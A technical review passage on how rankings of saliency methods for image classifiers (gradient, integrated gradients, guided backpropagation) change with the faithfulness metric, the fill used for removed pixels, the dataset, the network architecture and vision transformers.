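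Changing only the fill colour could change the ranking of the methods. Stassin and colleagues repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random fill, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 when half the pairs of methods have switched places. For the deletion test, τ was sometimes below 0.2, meaning that about 40% of the pairs changed order. τ stayed above 0.85 throughout only for a test that removes whole patches. The 2019 infidelity test on multiplied maps also removes whole patches, which is weak evidence that its ranking is stable too, but not enough to assume that the ranking would stay the same if the squares were white instead of black.

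In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen reached similar conclusions on breast MRI scans with a newer kind of network, the vision transformer. It divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each patch when processing the others, a calculation called attention. They ran deletion and insertion tests, removing patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or excluding them from the attention calculation so that the network never received them.

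When Poolpol and colleagues removed patches by blacking them out, the deletion score was 0.355 for a random ranking and between 0.346 and 0.358 for every real method. With attention masking, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. The black patches evidently disturbed the network so much that it hardly mattered which patches were removed. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the two leading methods swapped places depending on the kind of removal, but this finding is weaker because the methods' confidence intervals overlap heavily. They did not test Grad, IG or GBP.

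Their other result bears on GBP, whose maps barely depend on the class. Some methods explain a particular class, while others produce one map for all classes. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of a leading class-specific method over the classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Much of its advantage had come from information about which class to explain. A method can gain little from this information when tested on images with a single kind of object, like those in the 2019 study.

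### Whether better measurement could settle the ranking

Rong and colleagues attribute the disagreement between tests mainly to measurement error. On this view, each map has a true degree of faithfulness, each test measures it with some error, and the tests will converge as researchers remove the errors. The rise in agreement from about zero to about 0.6 is good evidence that errors caused part of the disagreement.

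Shanklin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that much of the disagreement between metrics is not error. They compared infidelity with two metrics based on the inputs that an attribution map marks as most important. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's score when those inputs are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those inputs are kept. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The two metrics are close to single steps of a deletion test and an insertion test, respectively.

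Their example has four inputs and a full score of 20. Removing only input 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The score is 1 with only inputs 1 and 2 kept, 7 with 2 and 3, 6 with 3 and 4, and 5 with 1 and 4. They score three maps on comprehensiveness and sufficiency using each map's top two inputs, and on infidelity by removing one input at a time.

| Map | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
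|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map ranks first on one metric, and any two metrics rank at least one pair of maps in opposite orders. The map with perfect infidelity scores worst on both of the other metrics. It correctly shows that removing input 1 alone lowers the output by 12 points, but inputs 1 and 2 produce almost no output without the other two inputs.

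Better measurement could not remove this conflict. The numbers in the table are exact, all three metrics use the same baseline, and the score never falls when an input is added. The metrics disagree because they test different interpretations of the four attribution numbers, and the numbers alone don't determine which interpretation is intended. Shanklin and colleagues therefore describe faithfulness as an incompletely specified requirement, because an explanation must be accurate but someone still has to decide what it means. They show that eight existing metrics, including infidelity and insertion, differ only in which altered inputs they compare, which network responses count as good, and how they combine the results. ROAR falls outside their scheme because it changes the network itself.

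An invented example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real classifiers. The two explanations are also compatible. Better filling reduces the error caused by a black patch that confuses the network, but even perfect filling wouldn't settle whether a map should predict the effect of removing one pixel or a whole region. Rong and colleagues similarly concede that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may not even be desirable, since one method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Sarpong and Commey also argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

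Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a metric by the purpose of the explanation. They apply this advice to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, stating the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values gives each of the first two factors half of their joint effect, or 2 points, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. An applicant looking for errors in the record would therefore not be told about the two entries most worth checking.

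A definite purpose doesn't always determine how to treat joint effects. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that corrects one factor at a time gives both a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the applicant's interests count against splitting joint effects but don't determine what rule should replace it.

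## How the ranking changes with the dataset and the model

The ranking of saliency methods can change with the dataset and the network, even when the metric stays the same. Yeh and colleagues (2019) found that guided backpropagation had 40% lower infidelity than the gradient on ImageNet but tied with it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a different network and different square perturbations for each dataset, so it is unclear from their scores alone which of these differences affected the ranking. Two benchmarks from 2024 cover many more combinations of dataset and network, and few of their rankings hold from one combination to another.

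### Eight datasets under one procedure

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 saliency methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each.

| Images | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) | Small network with two convolutional layers |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-20 |
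| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18 |

The image size and architecture are the same within each row, so any change in the results across a row must come from the images, the weights the network learned from them, or chance.

Gevaert and colleagues measured infidelity with both 2019 perturbations, the noisy baseline and the blanked squares, and kept the optimal scaling and the 1,000 draws per image. For max-sensitivity, they kept the radius of 0.1 and the 50 draws. Their scores are still hard to compare with the 2019 scores. They shifted and rescaled the pixel values so that zero is the dataset's average, which makes an all-zero image grey rather than black. They also describe max-sensitivity as the largest change at any single pixel rather than the straight-line distance between two maps. Scores defined this way would tend to shrink as images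 grow, whatever the method, because a typical value in a map of unit length is about 0.036 on MNIST and below 0.005 on ImageNet.

A paired t-test checked whether each method scored better on each metric than a map of random values between 0 and 1. The test takes the difference between the two scores on each image and checks whether the average difference is too large to be chance. A method passed if p < 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for testing many methods at once. With 256 images and 17 methods, an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to pass. This is a low bar, so two methods that both pass may still have very different scores.

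The article reports infidelity and max-sensitivity results as effect sizes, not as scores for each method. It shows each significant result as a square whose size and colour represent Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Gevaert and colleagues also divide every effect by the largest one for that metric, so a reader can see which methods did best but not how good the best one was.

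IG and Grad were probably compared in different formats. In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) define IG as a map multiplied by the image and Grad as a raw map. Their infidelity formula multiplies every map by the perturbation, which suits raw maps. If they applied the formula as printed, IG's score counts the image twice, and its position relative to Grad is not good evidence for or against IG's 2019 lead on MNIST.

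### What holds across the eight datasets and what reverses

On MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, GBP and SmoothGrad did significantly worse than most of the other methods. So did the deconvnet, VarGrad (which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of their mean) and the CAM methods, which build a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. The image size, number of classes and architecture are the same for both datasets, so switching from digits to clothes seems enough to change a method's ranking.

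The result also counts against the 2019 impression that smoothing is a safe improvement, but the result may depend on the statistics used. The 2022 version used a rank-based test and reported median differences, and it describes no such exception for FashionMNIST. A few images with very bad scores can shift an average a lot while barely changing the median.

The ranking reverses most clearly between two methods outside the 2019 study. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over many reference images to approximate Shapley values. DeepSHAP has the stronger theoretical basis but takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP had the better score on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, the simplest dataset, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of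 images for almost all metrics.

Gevaert and colleagues ran the randomisation test on eight datasets with every layer randomised. They counted a rank correlation above 0.2 between the maps from the trained and random networks as a failure. Grad and IG passed on all eight datasets, while GBP failed on all of them. This fits the theory that GBP partly redraws the image, since both maps would then resemble the same picture. XRAI, which assigns importance to regions of the image, was less consistent, passing on MNIST but failing on other datasets.

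On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three datasets of large photographs, the ranking also depended on the metric. Methods with coarse maps, which highlight whole regions, did better on some metrics, while methods with finer maps (DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a variant of IG) did better on others. On SVHN, however, several methods beat the random map on every metric.

Most metrics, including infidelity, correlated only weakly with one another. Changing the fill used to remove pixels mattered less than changing the metric. On ImageNet, deletion scores with the average colour and with random values had a correlation of 0.85, though the correlation for insertion was 0.54. Stassin and colleagues found that a new fill colour could reorder the methods in a deletion test. Both findings can hold because Gevaert and colleagues correlated each method's scores across images, then averaged the correlations over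 methods. Two fills can therefore produce similar IG scores across photographs but rank IG and GBP differently.

They also measured how consistently each metric ranks the methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the ranking is identical on every image and 0 if it is random. Most metrics had low values, and most were more consistent on the two greyscale datasets than on the others, but max-sensitivity was one of two that were consistent in general. An average ranking by stability is therefore likely to apply to most individual images, while an average ranking by faithfulness may not. This is another reason to trust IG's 2019 lead in stability more than any of the infidelity rankings.

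Because the results transfer poorly, Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a new benchmark for each use. They suggest a pilot on a small number of images to choose the metrics, then the randomisation test, and only then the full comparison. This procedure would rule out GBP at the randomisation test, before its infidelity is measured.

### Six networks and two removal orders

Gevaert and colleagues used one architecture for each image size, so they could not separate the effect of the network from that of the image size. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* introduces Meta-Rank, a benchmark that varies both the dataset and the network. It covers eight methods, including gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and six convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121. The four datasets are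 ImageNet, Places-365, Food-101 and NWPU-RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes. The researchers tested 13 combinations of dataset and network, each once with the most important pixels removed first and once with the least important removed first, for a total of 26 cases.

In each case, they ranked the eight methods by the area under the curve produced by removing pixels. They then compared the rankings across cases and counted a Spearman correlation above 0.8 as strong.

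| What differs between the two cases | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

With eight methods, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.76 if a single method moves four places and the rest keep their order. The lack of a strong correlation can therefore be due to just one method behaving differently. Such a move still matters to a user who picks a method from someone else's ranking. The gap between 2 and 5 out of 18 is too small to show that the network matters more than the dataset.

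On VGG-19 with the most important pixels removed first, GBP was among the best methods on ImageNet but third from last on Food-101. The architecture, the removal order and the code for GBP were presumably the same, so the reversal must come from the photographs and the trained weights. GBP's low infidelity on ImageNet in 2019 might likewise have disappeared on another set of large photographs. The ranking can also change with the network. LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution, was the worst method for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

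Rankings were far more stable within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on the aerial images, the order after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) differed by only one change from the orders after 100 and 150, and by slightly more from the order after 50. This held for both removal orders. The stability makes sense because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one. A developer can therefore probably keep a ranking while continuing to train the same network, but these results don't show whether it would hold for a second copy trained from new random weights.

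The researchers also repeated four cases with ROAD, which fills removed pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours. No two cases had strongly correlated rankings, so ROAD's more natural filling did not make rankings transfer between cases.

Meta-Rank combines the 26 rankings into one score per method. If method p beats method q in a share P of the cases, the scores κ should satisfy

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

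The eight methods give 28 pairwise equations for eight unknown scores, so the solution fits them only approximately. IG ranks second with 2.07, Grad fourth with −0.05 and GBP sixth with −0.26. If the logarithm is natural, these scores imply that IG beats Grad in about 89% of cases and Grad beats GBP in about 55%.

Most of IG's large lead over Grad comes from multiplying the map by the image rather than from integrating gradients along a path. When Grad is also multiplied by the image, it has the best score, 2.32, slightly ahead of IG. This agrees with the 2019 infidelity scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where multiplied Grad and IG were nearly tied, but not with those on MNIST.

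### Why curvature limits both of Grad's scores

A network with the same slope everywhere would give Grad perfect scores. Its map would never change, and it would predict the effect of every perturbation exactly. Yeh and colleagues measure curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from one image to the next. If its size is at most L near the image, it limits Grad's max-sensitivity as well as its infidelity. For unscaled maps,

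max-sensitivity ≤ L × r

infidelity ≤ (L²/2) × E[‖I‖⁴]

where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and I is the perturbation. For a single pixel with f(x) = x², L is 2. At x = 1 the slope is 2, and it changes by 0.2 within a radius of 0.1, which is exactly L × r. Blanking the pixel lowers the score by 1, but Grad predicts a loss of 2. Its infidelity is therefore 1, within the limit of 2.

The published max-sensitivity scores use maps scaled to unit length, so they depend on the curvature relative to the slope. Halving all of a network's class scores therefore leaves max-sensitivity unchanged but cuts infidelity to a quarter.

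Yeh and colleagues also try to bound the sensitivity from the weights alone, for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. For each layer, they square the size of the weight matrix and divide by 4, then they multiply all the results together and by r. This limit can be too low. For the network softplus(0.1 × softplus(x)), the formula gives a maximum curvature of 0.000625, but the curvature at x = 0 is about 0.0136. The general idea is still sound, because large weights do allow a network to curve more sharply. None of these limits applies directly to ReLU networks.

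### The adversarially trained network

One way to get a smoother network is adversarial training, in which each training image carries the small change that most increases the network's error. Yeh and colleagues prove for two-class problems that

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε × average slope + (ε²/2) × average curvature

where ε is the size of the change and the curvature is the largest value near each image. They conclude that adversarial training keeps the slope and curvature small. The inequality does not prove this, because it runs in the wrong direction. A small right-hand side guarantees a small adversarial loss, but a small adversarial loss does not guarantee a small slope or curvature. The case for adversarial training has to rest on experiments.

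They compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one, using multiplied maps.

| Map | Max-sensitivity, ordinary | Max-sensitivity, adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| IG | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| GBP | 2.36 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Optimal map for blanked squares | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

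IG has the best scores of the three gradient-based methods on both networks, so changing the training did not change which of them ranked first.

Infidelity falls by a factor of 6.7 for Grad and GBP, 8.5 for IG, 8.6 for SHAP and about 7.7 for the optimal map. The simplest explanation for most of the fall is that the new network's class scores vary roughly 2.8 times less, which would lower every infidelity score by a factor of 7.7. More accurate maps alone should have brought Grad closer to the optimal map, but its infidelity went from about five times the optimal score to about six times. The first draft's correlations do show that Grad's map became a better guide to scattered changes in brightness, but there is no comparable evidence for blanked squares.

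On the ordinary network, Grad, IG and GBP all have max-sensitivity scores above 2, which is impossible for maps of unit length. Their scores are 4.1 to 4.4 times those in the main results, while the scores for SHAP and the optimal map are the same in both. The most likely explanation is that the authors scaled the gradient-based maps differently from the other two, which would mean the methods in that column can't be compared.

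The size of the benefit from adversarial training is also uncertain. As reported, Grad's max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21, a factor of 11. If the 0.21 comes from maps of unit length, it should be compared with the 0.56 in the main results, and the factor is 2.7. Stability improved either way, but the larger figure isn't reliable without knowing how the maps were scaled.

### What else changes along with the dataset

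The limits set by curvature depend on image size and square size. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves an ImageNet crop 14 times as far as an MNIST digit in straight-line distance. Square size has an even larger effect on the infidelity limit, which depends on the fourth power of the perturbation's length, so doubling a square's width raises the limit 16-fold. The table compares the limits for networks with equal curvature, using the largest square on each dataset and assuming that it covers a completely white area.

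| Relative to MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on max-sensitivity | 2 | 14 |
| Limit on infidelity | 46 | 729 |
| Grad's published infidelity, multiplied map | 6.7 | 0.1 |

Grad's infidelity on ImageNet is a tenth of its infidelity on MNIST, although the upper bound for equal curvature is 729 times as high. So either the ImageNet network's output curves much less per unit of brightness, or the bounds are very loose, and probably both are true. Either way, the network affects infidelity at least as much as image size does.

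Some differences between datasets, such as the size of the class scores and MNIST's black background, affect all three methods equally. Squares that fall entirely on black cause no error for any multiplied map, so they lower the infidelity of Grad, IG and GBP in the same proportion. This makes MNIST look easier without changing the ranking.

The ranking can change when a different kind of perturbation dominates the average. For example, the large square perturbations on ImageNet may favour guided backpropagation. The ranking also depends on what the images show, because a method that marks outlines and textures should do better when the object has more of them than its surroundings.

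### Vision transformers

Both of the 2024 benchmarks left out vision transformers. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) is broader, covering 17 saliency methods, 20 metrics and a variety of architectures. It also includes attention-based methods and three-dimensional data. It reports that individual metrics are not trustworthy on their own.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests the change of architecture more directly. It runs 13 methods on eight networks and measures max-sensitivity along with faithfulness, localisation, complexity and compute requirements. The methods include Grad, IG and SmoothGrad but not GBP, and the metrics do not include infidelity. The paper finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. However, seven of the eight networks are transformers, so the comparison depends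 heavily on a single convolutional network. Meta-Rank often found different orders for two convolutional networks, so some of the disagreement might have appeared even between convolutional networks.

Their explanations for particular failures are more informative. Swin, for example, is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. This limits how gradients pass between patches in different windows and can leave marks along the window edges in a saliency map. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, gave maps that were consistently stable but located the object poorly, so stability did not indicate accuracy here, just as it did not for GBP in the two-pixel network.

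GBP faces a more basic problem on these networks, because its special rule applies only at ReLUs. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) notes that the vision transformer uses a different function, GELU:

GELU(z) = z × P(Z ≤ z)

where Z is a standard normal random variable. *DAVE* (2026) describes GELU and the similar function Swish as the input multiplied by a smooth gate. A program that attaches the guided rule to ReLUs would find none in such a network and would return Grad's map under GBP's name. The two methods would then get the same infidelity, and their max-sensitivity would differ only through the random draws.

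Extending the GBP rule to GELU requires choosing whether to remove negative signals before or after multiplying by the slope. The order doesn't matter for ReLU, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. But a GELU with input −1 has a slope of about −0.08, so it passes a weak signal with the opposite sign. If a signal of −1 arrives from the layer above, removing negative signals first leaves nothing to pass, while multiplying first turns the signal into 0.08, which the rule keeps. The two versions would produce different maps, so a GBP score for a vision transformer means little unless the tester specifies the order.
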